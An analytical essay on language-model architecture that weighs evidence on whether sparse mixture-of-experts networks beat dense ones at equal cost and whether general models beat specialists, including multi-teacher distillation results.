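Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models have a more basic problem than their attention or the order in which they write. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he argued that an intelligent system needs a world model, which predicts the consequences of possible actions so that the system can plan. He proposed training it to predict an abstract representation of what comes next, without the details that are impossible to predict. For example, a system can predict that a car will turn left without predicting how every leaf beside the road will move. His objection also applies to diffusion models and looped networks, because both still learn by predicting tokens.

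In talks, LeCun has added that errors accumulate when a model writes one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of making the answer irreversibly wrong, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be right only 37% of the time. But this assumes that the error rate stays constant and that the model can never recover. A model can correct mistakes that it detects in its reasoning or by running tests on its code.

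A more general reply is that predicting text can require a model of what the text describes. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and in 2022 they reported that its internal vectors encoded the state of the board. When they altered the encoded board, the network's predicted moves changed to match. Othello has a few exact rules and the move list determines the whole position, whereas written descriptions of the physical world leave out most of what happens. The result is therefore much weaker evidence that predicting text can produce a model of the physical world. This makes LeCun's objection more persuasive for robotics than for mathematics or programming, where text can state the whole problem and software can often check the answer.

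## Whether sparse networks beat dense ones at equal cost

Researchers have trained well over a thousand small networks to measure how much sparsity helps, and their results seem to conflict. Much of the conflict arises because different teams held different quantities equal. A sparse network can match a dense one in training compute, total parameters, training data or serving cost, but not in all of them at once.

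Take a dense network with 8 billion parameters that trains on 160 billion tokens, the ratio Hoffmann's team recommended. Suppose its sparse rivals use a quarter of their parameters on each token. By the usual rule for training compute, the possible comparisons are:

| | Total parameters | Active per token | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 8B | 8B | 160B | 7.7 × 10²¹ |
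| Sparse, with equal compute and data | 32B | 8B | 160B | 7.7 × 10²¹ |
| Sparse, with equal total size and data | 8B | 2B | 160B | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
| Sparse, with equal total size and compute | 8B | 2B | 640B | 7.7 × 10²¹ |

The 32-billion-parameter network needs four times the memory of the dense one. The last network fits in the same memory as the dense one but needs four times as much text. The evidence for sparse networks is strongest when only compute is held equal. At equal memory, a sparse network can still outperform a dense one, but usually needs more data to do so.

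### Why the early results were pessimistic

In 2022, Clark and colleagues at DeepMind found that the benefit of routing shrinks as networks grow. They fitted this formula:

log L = a log N + b log E + c (log N)(log E) + d

L is the loss, N is the size of the network before the extra experts are added, and E is the number of experts, adjusted so that the benefit levels off at the extremes. When log E rises by one, log L changes by b + c log N. The fitted b was negative and c was positive, so extra experts lowered the loss, but by less in larger networks. If this trend had continued, sparsity would have been of little use in the largest models, which cost the most to train.

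Krajewski and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2024. Their formula looks more like Chinchilla's:

L = c + (a + g/G^γ)/N^α + b/D^β

Here G is how many times smaller each expert is than an ordinary feed-forward part, and D is the number of training tokens. They found that the advantage of sparse networks grows with the training budget, as long as the designer chooses the expert size and training length to suit that budget.

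Clark's formula has no D because his team trained every network on a fixed amount of data. Tian, Chen and colleagues argue in *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) that this put the sparse networks at a disadvantage. They measured the best way to divide a training budget between computation per token and number of tokens. The best number of tokens for a sparse network, calculated from their formulas, is about 1.3 times that for a dense one at a budget of 10¹⁸ FLOP and 1.8 times at 10²² FLOP (about 320 billion tokens against 180 billion). A fixed dataset therefore leaves sparse networks more undertrained as the budget grows, which could explain why Clark's team saw the benefit of sparsity shrink.

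Training curves support this explanation. When Tian and colleagues trained a dense and a sparse network on the same trillion tokens, the dense one learned faster at first, but the sparse one caught up later. A team that stopped both runs early would have concluded that the dense design was better.

Tian and colleagues also tuned the learning rate and the batch size, the amount of text processed between updates, separately for each budget. At large budgets, sparse networks did best with larger batches and slightly lower learning rates. Each expert learns from only part of a batch, so a batch size that suits a dense network can give each expert too little text per update.

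### How much training compute sparsity saves

Tian and colleagues express the benefit as efficiency leverage, the compute a dense network needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute a sparse one needs. A leverage of 2 means that the sparse network needs half as much. They trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. In the main experiments they kept the computation per token constant and varied the number of experts from 2 to 256, with budgets of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The loss fell every time they added experts. They fitted the leverage as:

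EL = Â^(a + d log C + β log G + γ (log G)²)

C is the training budget, and Â is approximately the share of experts used plus 0.016. The constant makes the benefit level off when the share is very small. Tian and colleagues define G so that each expert is half as large as under Krajewski's definition. The coefficients are a = 1.23, d = −0.0761, β = −0.117 and γ = 0.0167.

For a network that uses 3.1% of its experts, with G = 12 and a budget of 10²² FLOP, Â is 0.0473 and the exponent is −0.649. The leverage is therefore 0.0473^−0.649, or 7.2. This matches the paper's own prediction of just over 7 if the logarithm of C has base 10 and that of G has base 2. The same calculation for other settings gives:

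| Share of experts used | Leverage at 10²⁰ FLOP | Leverage at 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| 3.1% | 4.6 | 7.2 |
| 0.8% | 6.3 | 11.2 |

At 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the scale of the largest published runs, the formula gives a leverage of about 14 for the 3.1% network. But that budget is more than 30,000 times larger than those used for the fit, so the figure is little more than a guess.

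Expert size matters less than the share of experts used. Krajewski's team found that smaller experts always helped. Tian and colleagues, who tried even smaller experts, found that loss was lowest at a granularity (G) of around 12 and rose again as experts shrank further. Uneven routing made the best expert size larger.

To test the formula beyond the compute budgets used to fit it, Tian and colleagues trained Ling-mini-beta, a sparse model that has 17.5 billion parameters and uses 0.85 billion per token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. Both processed the same trillion tokens. By the usual rule for estimating training compute, the sparse model took 5.1 × 10²¹ FLOP and the dense one took 3.7 × 10²². The sparse model averaged 45.5 over 34 benchmarks, and the dense one averaged 44.0.

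This is good evidence for a large saving, but the paper slightly overstates it. The introduction claims a lower final loss for the sparse model, while the detailed results describe its loss as nearly matching the dense model's, with a gap of about 0.01. A third of the sparse model's benchmark lead comes from HumanEval-Plus, a programming test on which it scored 51.8 and the dense model 35.4. HumanEval-Plus checks the same problems as the original HumanEval more strictly, yet both models scored higher on it, so the two tests probably used different set-ups. Without HumanEval-Plus, the lead shrinks from 1.5 points to 1.1. The sevenfold claim only requires the models to be about equal, and they still are.

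Moonshot AI ran small experiments for the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) to measure the value of further sparsity in networks that were already sparse. Each network used eight routed experts and one shared expert per token, and only the total number of experts varied. To reach a loss of 1.5, a network with a sparsity of 48 needed 1.69 times less compute than one with a sparsity of 8, 1.39 times less than one with a sparsity of 16, and 1.15 times less than one with 32. Each doubling of sparsity, from 8 to 16 and from 16 to 32, saved about 17% of the compute but doubled the memory for the routed experts. Loss was still falling at 48, but Moonshot stopped there because more experts would have made the system harder to run. The experiments had no dense baseline, so they don't measure how much compute a sparse network saves over a dense one.

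Abnar and colleagues also found in 2025 that larger, sparser networks do better for a fixed training budget, and Tian and colleagues note that their own results agree. Because several independent teams have found the same pattern at small scale, it is unlikely to be an accident of one team's data or software.

### What remains of the saving on real hardware

The Marin project compared sparse and dense training at a larger compute budget. Its biggest dense model in the Delphi series has 25 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens, according to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*. That took about 10²³ FLOP, roughly as much as Marin's 129-billion-parameter sparse model. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that the sparse run was 6.7 times as efficient as the dense recipe in theory, but only 3.6 times as efficient in practice on Google's TPU v4 chips. The comparison seems to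 cover the whole training recipe, so some of the gain may come from changes other than sparsity.

Marin's chips delivered only a little over half of the theoretical saving. Wojdyla (2026), in *Expert parallelism at hero scale*, explains that a sparse network loses time to communication between chips, to padding (empty slots that fill up an expert's batch) and to less efficient software for many small multiplications. Marin's later 535-billion-parameter run reached 21.5% of its chips' theoretical speed, while Meta reported 38% to 43% for the dense Llama 3.1 405B. The two runs used different chips and software, so the comparison isn't clean, but the difference is in the expected direction.

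To keep its chips busy, Marin also gave each expert a fixed capacity and dropped the 3.4% of token assignments that exceeded it. In return, spreading the experts over many chips let Marin train a network of 535 billion parameters instead of 360 billion, with the same number of active parameters.

A developer in Meta's position in 2024 would have found it hard to give up a 3.6-fold saving for simplicity. The dense design still appeals to a team that has software that runs dense networks well and no time to write anything better.

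### Equal memory

When hardware limits the total number of parameters, a developer can't add experts, so a sparser network does less computation on each token. The developer can compensate by using the saved compute to process more tokens, as in the last row of the first table.

Ludziejewski and colleagues fitted a single formula to dense and sparse networks in 2025. According to Tian and colleagues, that work showed that a sparse network can outperform a dense one even when total parameters or memory use are limited. This is a much stronger result than better performance at equal compute, because the sparse network can't benefit from extra storage.

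*Can Mixture-of-Experts Surpass Dense LLMs* (2025) sets even stricter conditions. It criticizes comparisons that fix only the data or only the compute, and tests whether a sparse network can beat a dense one when total parameters, compute and data are all equal. In its experiments, networks that used about 20% of their parameters per token beat dense ones of the same total size for the same compute. Because each token took less compute, the sparse networks needed more tokens to use the same total. The paper met the equal-data condition by training them on the same text more than once.

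Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts*, seem at first to contradict the finding that sparser is better. They ran 446 experiments at the Chinese company Tencent, with between 133 million and 3.4 billion total parameters, and checked the result on models of up to 9 billion. They concluded that a network can be too sparse as well as too dense. The simpler version of their formula is:

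L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/N_a^α + h N_a/N + ε

N is now the total number of parameters and N_a is the number active for each token. The third term falls as N_a rises, because each token gets more computation. The fourth rises, because with the total fixed, larger experts mean fewer experts to choose from. To find the active share, N_a/N, that best balances the two effects, we set the derivative with respect to N_a to zero. This share is proportional to N^(−α/(1+α)), so it shrinks as networks grow. Zhao and colleagues put it at 43% for a network with 20 billion parameters and 20% for one with a trillion.

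They kept total size constant, whereas Tian's team and Moonshot kept computation per token constant and let total size grow, so the results are compatible. If memory is the limit, more active parameters help up to a point, and if computation is the limit, more experts help.

The optimum of 20% to 43% also does not account for the computation needed to use so many parameters on each token. When Zhao and colleagues included it, the best share fell to between 5% and 9%, or 50 to 90 billion parameters per token for a trillion-parameter network. Amazon's Ergo fits this range, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3 are sparser. The estimate for a trillion parameters was extrapolated from models at least a hundred times smaller, so it is weak evidence that either of the sparser models is badly designed.

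The formula may underestimate well-tuned dense networks. It predicts that a network using nearly all its parameters does worse than one using 43%, despite the extra computation. But the nearly dense networks were still mixtures of experts, with a handful of very large experts and a router that could go wrong, which a dense network doesn't have.

Wan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization*, recommend reporting computation per token, active parameters and total parameters together. In one comparison, three networks needed nearly the same computation per token but had between 5.28 and 10.02 billion parameters in total. Choosing the one with the lowest loss is a reasonable way to save compute, but it may nearly double the memory required without anyone noticing. After training more than 670 sparse models, they also found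 that the range of nearly optimal designs widens as budgets grow, so a developer of a large model can probably use fewer experts to save memory with little increase in loss.

### Limited data and the cost of serving

With equal data and no limit on memory, sparse networks need less compute than dense ones to reach the same quality. Ling-mini-beta is one example, and another is DeepSeek's early 16-billion-parameter DeepSeekMoE, which used 2.8 billion parameters per token and performed about as well as a dense model with 7 billion.

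The comparison is less clear when a developer runs out of new text. Sparse networks do best with more tokens, so a shortage affects them sooner, and repeating the text may not solve the problem. For OpenMoE 2, a project on sparse diffusion models, Ni and colleagues also trained ordinary left-to-right networks on repeated data, and the sparse one did worst of these. A likely reason is that a network with more parameters can more easily memorise repeated text instead of learning patterns that apply elsewhere. The result is hard to reconcile with the success of repeated text in *Can Mixture-of-Experts Surpass Dense LLMs*, where the sparse networks had no more parameters than the dense ones. Both the number of repetitions and the network's total size may matter.

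Training compute doesn't determine serving cost. Ling-mini-beta does about a seventh as much arithmetic per token as the dense model it is compared with but needs nearly three times the memory, so which is cheaper to serve depends on the hardware and the number of users.

Long texts reduce the benefit of sparsity further, because attention accounts for more of the computation. In *Kimi K2*, Moonshot calculated that doubling the number of attention heads from 64 to 128 would raise the computation per token by 83% for a text of 128,000 tokens. The existing 64 heads must therefore account for about 83% of the total. Even if the experts required no computation, the model would save at most about a sixth of its arithmetic on a text of that length. Reducing the computation used by attention then helps much more than making the network sparser.

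### Knowledge and reasoning

A lower loss may also reflect more improvement in some abilities than in others. Critics of sparsity argue that extra experts mainly store facts, while reasoning depends on how much computation each token gets. If so, a sparse and a dense network with the same loss could differ a lot in what they can do.

Jelassi and colleagues proved in *Mixture of Parrots* (2024) that some problems about graphs, which are sets of points joined by links, can't be solved by any number of experts of a certain width, while a slightly wider dense network solves them easily. They then trained networks with increasing numbers of experts but the same number of active parameters. As the number of experts grew, performance on memorisation kept improving, but reasoning levelled off.

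A proof of this kind applies to a single pass through the network, so the limit is less severe for a model that writes out its reasoning. But Nakamura and colleagues found in 2025 that very sparse models still fell short on reasoning tasks. They trained families of networks with a fixed compute budget and varied the total and active parameters. As total size grew, knowledge scores rose, but reasoning scores levelled off and sometimes fell, even as the training loss kept improving. Neither reinforcement learning nor more computation at the time of use made up the difference.

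Theory gives the critics some support. In *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026) derives a worst-case guarantee on error that depends on the active parameters, plus a term for the number of possible routes. Real networks may do much better than this guarantee, so we can't use it to estimate how large the difference is.

Ling-mini-beta and its dense counterpart allow a more direct test, since they trained on the same data. Their scores don't fit the claim that sparsity harms reasoning in general, although it may harm some kinds of reasoning. The sparse model has nearly three times the total parameters and a seventh of the active ones, so under that claim it should have been better at knowledge and worse at reasoning. It scored slightly higher on MMLU, at 53.1 against 51.1. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it scored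 only 35.7 against 48.0, by far its worst result relative to the dense model. But it scored higher on the MATH problems, at 29.8 against 23.7, and on a test of multi-step logic, at 61.3 against 55.6.

The base models in *DeepSeek-V4* show a similar pattern at a much larger scale. These are DeepSeek's own measurements, taken before the later training that turns a base model into an assistant:

| Test | V3.2 (37B of 671B active) | V4-Flash (13B of 284B) | V4-Pro (49B of 1.6T) |
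|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified (hard factual questions) | 28.3 | 30.1 | 55.2 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 83.3 | 82.8 | 85.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 87.6 | 86.9 | 87.5 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 60.5 | 57.4 | 64.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 62.8 | 69.5 | 76.8 |

V4-Pro scores far higher than V4-Flash on SimpleQA-Verified but almost the same on BIG-Bench Hard, which suggests that its extra parameters mostly store facts. But V4-Pro also activates more parameters per token, which may have helped. Since both models are sparse, comparing them doesn't show how a dense network would have done.

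The other rows fit the division between knowledge and reasoning less well. V4-Pro leads by about seven points on both mathematics and programming. All three models score about 87 on BIG-Bench Hard, so the test may be too easy to separate them. V3.2 has more than twice as many parameters as V4-Flash, both total and active, yet scores slightly lower on SimpleQA-Verified. Better data and training can evidently matter as much as a twofold difference in size.

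Extra experts probably help more with facts than with reasoning, at least in small networks with few active parameters. The evidence doesn't show that a sparse network with 50 or 100 billion active parameters reasons worse than a dense one that cost the same to train.

### The missing comparison

A convincing test would train a dense and a sparse network on the same text at the scale of a frontier model, with the same attention layers and settings tuned for each. The available pairs fall short of this in different ways. The table gives their training compute by the usual rule, except for Marin 32B, whose figure comes from Marin's statement that the sparse model used a tenth as much.

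| Dense model | Sparse model | Dense compute (FLOP) | Sparse compute (FLOP) | Same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense-6.1B | Ling-mini-beta | 3.7 × 10²² | 5.1 × 10²¹ | Yes |
| Mula-1B | Mula-7B-A1B | 2.4 × 10²² | 2.4 × 10²² | Yes |
| Delphi 25B | Marin 129B-A16B | 0.9 × 10²³ | 1.0 × 10²³ | Not established |
| Marin 32B | Marin 67B-A2B | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²³ | No |

*Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Intel trained two Mula models, one dense and one sparse, on the same four trillion tokens. Each has about a billion active parameters, so the pair is close to ideal for a comparison at equal compute and data, but both models are tiny by current standards.

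The last pair of models has the largest budgets but is the least controlled comparison. In *Post-Training in the Open*, Feuer (2026) reports that the sparse model, with a sixteenth of the active parameters, beat Marin 32B on the tests Marin had used at the dense model's launch. However, Marin had also improved its data and methods in the meantime. Dial warns that even the losses of Marin's two sparse models aren't comparable, because the 67-billion-parameter one trained on more code, which is easier to predict.

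No developer appears to have published a matched pair of sparse and dense models at frontier scale, though some may have trained one privately. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly a hundred times the compute of Marin's 129-billion-parameter run. A dense model with the same compute and data would have 49 billion parameters. If the data were also chosen to make the best use of that compute, at 20 tokens per parameter, a dense model would have about 280 billion parameters and train on 5.7 trillion tokens. A developer would have to train both dense models to find out whether V4-Pro's advantage comes from its sparsity or from the amount of text in its training.

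## Whether one general model beats specialists

In tests of general models against specialists, as in most tests of sparse networks against dense ones, the models differ in more than their design. A general model that beats a medical one may win only because it is larger or a year newer. A fair test starts both from the same network and keeps them the same size, but the best-known comparisons don't do this.

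### Finance and medicine

Bloomberg, the financial data company, built one of the first large specialists. BloombergGPT had 50 billion parameters, trained on a mixture of financial and general text, and clearly outperformed earlier models on financial tasks. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023) then evaluated GPT-4 on public financial tests, and GPT-4 did better on most of those for which BloombergGPT had scores. Both models appeared in March 2023. OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4's size, but it was almost certainly a much bigger project. Bloomberg also used internal tests that outsiders can't run, and a model trained on a company's own documents is most likely to win on tests like those.

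In 2023, GPT-4 outperformed Med-PaLM 2, a version of Google's PaLM 2 model tuned for medicine. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) gave GPT-4 no further training, but combined several prompting techniques into a method called Medprompt, which uses no medical expertise. With Medprompt, GPT-4 scored just over 90% on MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams. It made 27% fewer errors than Med-PaLM 2, the best specialist, which must therefore have scored about 86%. GPT-4 also needed only about a tenth as many model calls. But Google and OpenAI kept the sizes of their models secret, and better prompts might have helped Med-PaLM 2 too.

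*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared medical models with the general models they were built from, which removed the differences in size and age. Meditron-70B, for example, is Llama 2 70B with further training on clinical guidelines and research papers. The paper chose prompts for each model separately and tested whether differences in performance could be due to chance. Nearly all the medical language models, and all the medical models that also read images, failed to improve consistently on their general versions. Using one fixed prompt for every model and no significance tests would have made medical training look more useful than it was.

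This is much better evidence than the two GPT-4 comparisons, but it applies to particular training recipes. Further training can work: the mathematics specialist that Sukhbaatar's team made from Llama 2 7B more than doubled the base model's score on school problems. Medical papers are mostly public, and the general models had probably already been trained on many of them. A specialist has more to gain from text or practice that the general model never had.

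### Programming contests

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a specialist model with the model it was built from and with a later general model. OpenAI made the specialist, o1-ioi, by training o1, its first reasoning model, further on programming. It also designed a strategy for choosing which solutions to submit, which generated 10,000 solutions for each part of a problem, grouped the programs that gave the same outputs on test inputs, and ranked the groups. The table gives the models' ratings on CodeForces, a site for programming contests.

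| System | CodeForces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi, with further training only | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, rejecting solutions that fail the public tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi, with the full strategy | 2214 |
| o3, an early version | 2724 |

o1-ioi competed live in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, and scored 213 points out of 600. Submitting 50 of its solutions at random would have earned about 156. OpenAI later gave o3 the same problems, and it scored 395.64, above the gold threshold of about 360. o3 needed no elaborate strategy. OpenAI sampled 1,024 solutions per problem and submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. During training, o3 had learned to check its own work, for instance by writing a slow but reliable program and comparing the outputs.

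o3 was newer than the specialist and had more reinforcement learning, and the version that took the IOI test also had more recent training data, so this result is not the clear victory for general models that people often cite it as. Within one generation, the specialist beat the general model by 541 rating points, of which 134 came from training and 407 from the selection strategy, but the next general model overtook it.

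Since most of the gain came from the strategy, winning a contest may not require a specialist model. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems with OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-oss-120b and a similar method of grouping and ranking solutions.

Newer tests from Nvidia are more favourable to specialists. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) trained two of Nvidia's general models further on contest problems to produce Nano-CC and Ultra-CC. The table gives percentage scores for a single attempt on the IOI, the ICPC (a contest for university teams) and LiveCodeBench Pro, another set of contest problems.

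| Model | Type | Active parameters | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | General | 3B | 21.7 | 16.9 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | General | 3B | 40.8 | 32.0 | 58.4 |
| Nano-CC | Specialist | 3B | 48.5 | 51.0 | 71.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | General | 55B | 45.5 | 54.0 | 72.6 |
| Ultra-CC | Specialist | 55B | 50.7 | 57.4 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | General | 13B | 55.3 | 65.8 | 69.5 |
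| GLM 5.2 | General | – | 66.0 | 65.7 | 83.8 |

The specialist easily beats a general model that uses about as much compute per token. Nano-CC outscores Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has the same number of active parameters, by 8 to 19 points. It also beats Nemotron 3 Ultra on the IOI and comes close on the other two tests, with about an eighteenth of the active parameters. But GLM 5.2, a general model, outscores both specialists on all three tests, so a customer who wants the best result at any price would choose it.

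The small specialist also got most of its skill from a general model. Training on 1.2 million worked solutions generated by DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised Nano-CC's IOI score from 21.7% to 46.7%. Reinforcement learning added less than two points. Nano-CC outscored DeepSeek-V4-Flash only on LiveCodeBench Pro.

Specialising the larger model added only 5 points on the IOI, compared with 27 for the smaller one. Ultra-CC had fewer training examples and no reinforcement learning on contest problems, which may account for some of the difference. It also started from a teacher model in the Ultra project instead of the finished Ultra, so the gap between Ultra and Ultra-CC may not come entirely from specialisation. Still, Ultra-CC did better than Nano-CC on every test, and Ficek and colleagues conclude that light tuning of a strong model can beat heavy tuning of a weak one when cost isn't the main concern.

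A version of Ultra-CC prepared for the 2026 IOI scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human contestant scored 498.27. Nvidia ran it under the contestants' time and submission limits, but unofficially and without supervision. The system revised its solutions over several rounds using the scores of earlier submissions, so the result depends on the search method as well as the specialised weights.

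### Domain variants

Developers that explain how they made a coding variant usually describe tuning a copy of a general model. Nano-CC and Ultra-CC have the same architecture as the models they came from but different parameter values. The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes a longer process in which the company trained five specialists, for software engineering, web development, terminal use, web search and general tasks, and then merged them into a single coding model. Mistral, by contrast, replaced its separate coding model with a general model, Medium 3.5.

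Variants for cybersecurity or the life sciences are harder to classify from outside. A company can tune a copy of its model on the subject, or give approved customers the ordinary network with some safeguards switched off. It can sell either under a new name with restricted access, but only tuning changes what the network can do. A variant with fewer safeguards may score higher just because it refuses fewer questions. Unless the developer discloses which method it used, the variant is not evidence that specialisation works.

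### How DeepSeek merges its specialists

Kuaishou merged its coding specialists by on-policy distillation, the method DeepSeek used for its general model V4. This blurs the dispute, because the developer trains specialists and then releases only the general model that learned from them. DeepSeek fine-tuned each specialist for V4 on examples from its domain and then trained it with reinforcement learning. More than ten specialists then served as teachers for one student. *DeepSeek-V4* gives the objective that training minimises:

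L = Σ w_i × KL(student ‖ teacher_i), summed over the teachers

The weight w_i sets how much teacher i counts. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities for the next token are from the teacher's:

KL(student ‖ teacher) = Σ p(v) ln(p(v)/q(v)), summed over every possible token v

Here p is the student's probability and q is the teacher's. Suppose only two tokens are possible at one point in a mathematics problem. The student gives each 0.5, while the mathematics teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51. If training moves the student to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence falls to 0.04. The penalty is largest for tokens to which the student gives much more probability than the teacher does, so the student mainly learns to avoid tokens the teacher would rarely choose.

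Suppose a coding teacher is added that gives the two tokens probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. Its divergence from the original student is 0.02, so with equal weights the total is 0.5 × 0.51 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.27. Minimising this total would move the student to about 0.71 and 0.29, which matches neither teacher. The coding teacher should therefore have little or no weight on a mathematics problem. According to DeepSeek's report, the student learns from whichever specialist is relevant to the task.

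Comparing the probabilities of every token takes a lot of computing resources when the vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens. A less demanding method looks only at the token the student wrote. In the example, the training signal from the mathematics teacher would be ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.59, if the student wrote the first token and ln(0.1/0.5), or −1.61, if it wrote the second. This signal is right on average but noisy, and DeepSeek found that it often made training unstable. DeepSeek therefore compares full distributions. To save memory, it stores each teacher's final vectors and converts them into probabilities only when training needs them. Other developers use only the single-token signal. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model merged from seven specialists this way, although its developers' software could also handle full distributions.

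DeepSeek says it chose distillation because the alternatives often lower performance. Those alternatives are averaging the specialists' parameters and mixed reinforcement learning, which trains one model on all the domains together. DeepSeek used mixed reinforcement learning for V3.2 and dropped it for V4. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* keeps the V4 procedure and changes only the data and tasks.

Moonshot AI also distilled several teachers into one model for *Kimi K3*. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes nine teachers, one for each combination of three domains (general, agent work and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort. The merged model can therefore give short or long answers in any domain without a separate network for each. DeepSeek also trained specialists at different levels of effort, with different penalties for long reasoning.

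### Interference between tasks

In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) come close to fairly testing whether tasks interfere with one another. Working with the Chinese company Xiaomi, they started from one 30-billion-parameter model and trained separate specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. They also trained a single model on all three with mixed reinforcement learning, giving each domain roughly as many attempts as its specialist had. The mixed model achieved 88% of the specialists' improvement, so sharing a network reduced the gain by about an eighth.

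Training on one domain after another was worse. The model kept 98% of the specialist's gain in instruction following, which came first, but only 57% in mathematics, which came second. Its mathematics scores fell while it was learning software engineering.

Training on one kind of task can also improve performance on others. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), also from Xiaomi, found that reinforcement learning on coding-agent tasks improved the model's mathematics and general reasoning.

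*Open-MOPD* (Gao, Chi and colleagues, 2026) repeated much of this comparison on a 3-billion-parameter model in mathematics, coding and instruction following. The table shows how much of the specialists' gain each method kept. Ma and colleagues average the shares for the three domains, while Gao and colleagues calculate one share from the overall score, so small differences between the columns mean little.

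| Method | Ma and colleagues (30B) | Gao and colleagues (3B) |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging the specialists' parameters | 33% | 33% |
| Task arithmetic | 86% | 72% |
| Mixed reinforcement learning | 88% | 49% |
| On-policy distillation, basic version | 94% | 36% |
| On-policy distillation, corrected version | – | 83% |

Task arithmetic adds the specialists' changes to the starting model's parameters and lets the developer choose how strongly to apply them. Plain averaging of three specialists applies each specialist's changes at one third strength, which may be why it kept about a third of the gain in both studies.

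DeepSeek's preference for distillation therefore has good support at 30 billion parameters, but the basic version did badly at 3 billion. Gao and colleagues traced the problem mainly to an imbalance in training. Instruction-following tasks have short answers, so they supplied 20% of the prompts but only 1% of the tokens used to update the model. Disagreement between the teachers didn't seem to be the main cause. The corrected version gives each domain a fairer share of the tokens, puts more weight on domains where the student is still far from its teacher, and updates the student's probabilities more often. Some apparent interference between tasks may come from errors like this one rather than from limits on a network's capacity.

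Averaging can also be a useful first step. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) starts distillation from the average of several specialists that handle images and text. Its method reached a score in 50 updates that took the best version of Open-MOPD 120. But it used larger batches, so it needed only about a sixth fewer training queries.

The teachers also have to resemble the student. When Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics teacher with a much larger and stronger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, the student's score on AIME 2026, a mathematics contest, fell from 65% to 52%. With another version of the training loss, it fell below 1%. The initial divergence between student and teacher was about five times as large with the new teacher, so the student generated many tokens to which that teacher assigned low probability. A developer therefore can't simply merge the best specialists from other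 companies this way.

*Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student with larger teachers. On a set of agent tasks, ordinary fine-tuning on the teachers' answers recovered 99% of the teachers' skill, compared with 73% for on-policy distillation. But on tasks outside its training, the fine-tuned student lost 14.8 points, compared with 3.3 for the student trained with on-policy distillation. On-policy distillation may therefore be more useful for preserving a model's other abilities than for copying its teachers closely.

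### Teachers beside the merged student

The most direct evidence on whether a general model has to do worse than specialists comes from comparing the scores of the merged student and its teachers, since the models have the same size, age and starting point. Xiaomi published these scores for its 309-billion-parameter MiMo-V2-Flash. The table shows the eight tests on which a separately trained teacher was best. The last column is calculated from the scores.

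| Test | Before merging | Best specialist | Merged model | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 104% |
| HMMT February 2025 (mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 | 132% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 | 112% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 | 88% |
| τ²-Bench (using tools) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 | 119% |
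| τ²-Bench Telecom (using tools) | 92.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 | 113% |
| IFBench (instruction following) | 55.4 | 68.9 | 66.7 | 84% |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 | 32% |

The merged model matches or slightly beats the specialists on five tests and comes close on two more. On web research it keeps less than a third of the specialist's gain, which contradicts the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*'s claim that merging preserves the strongest teacher's performance in every domain. The web-research teacher was the only one of the eight trained by fine-tuning alone. Ma and colleagues' more favourable table for the same model omits this result because it lists only teachers trained with reinforcement learning. Merging also lowered the creative-writing score from 90.1 to 86.2, although the score for difficult general requests rose from 50.0 to 54.1. Xiaomi had no separate teacher for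 either.

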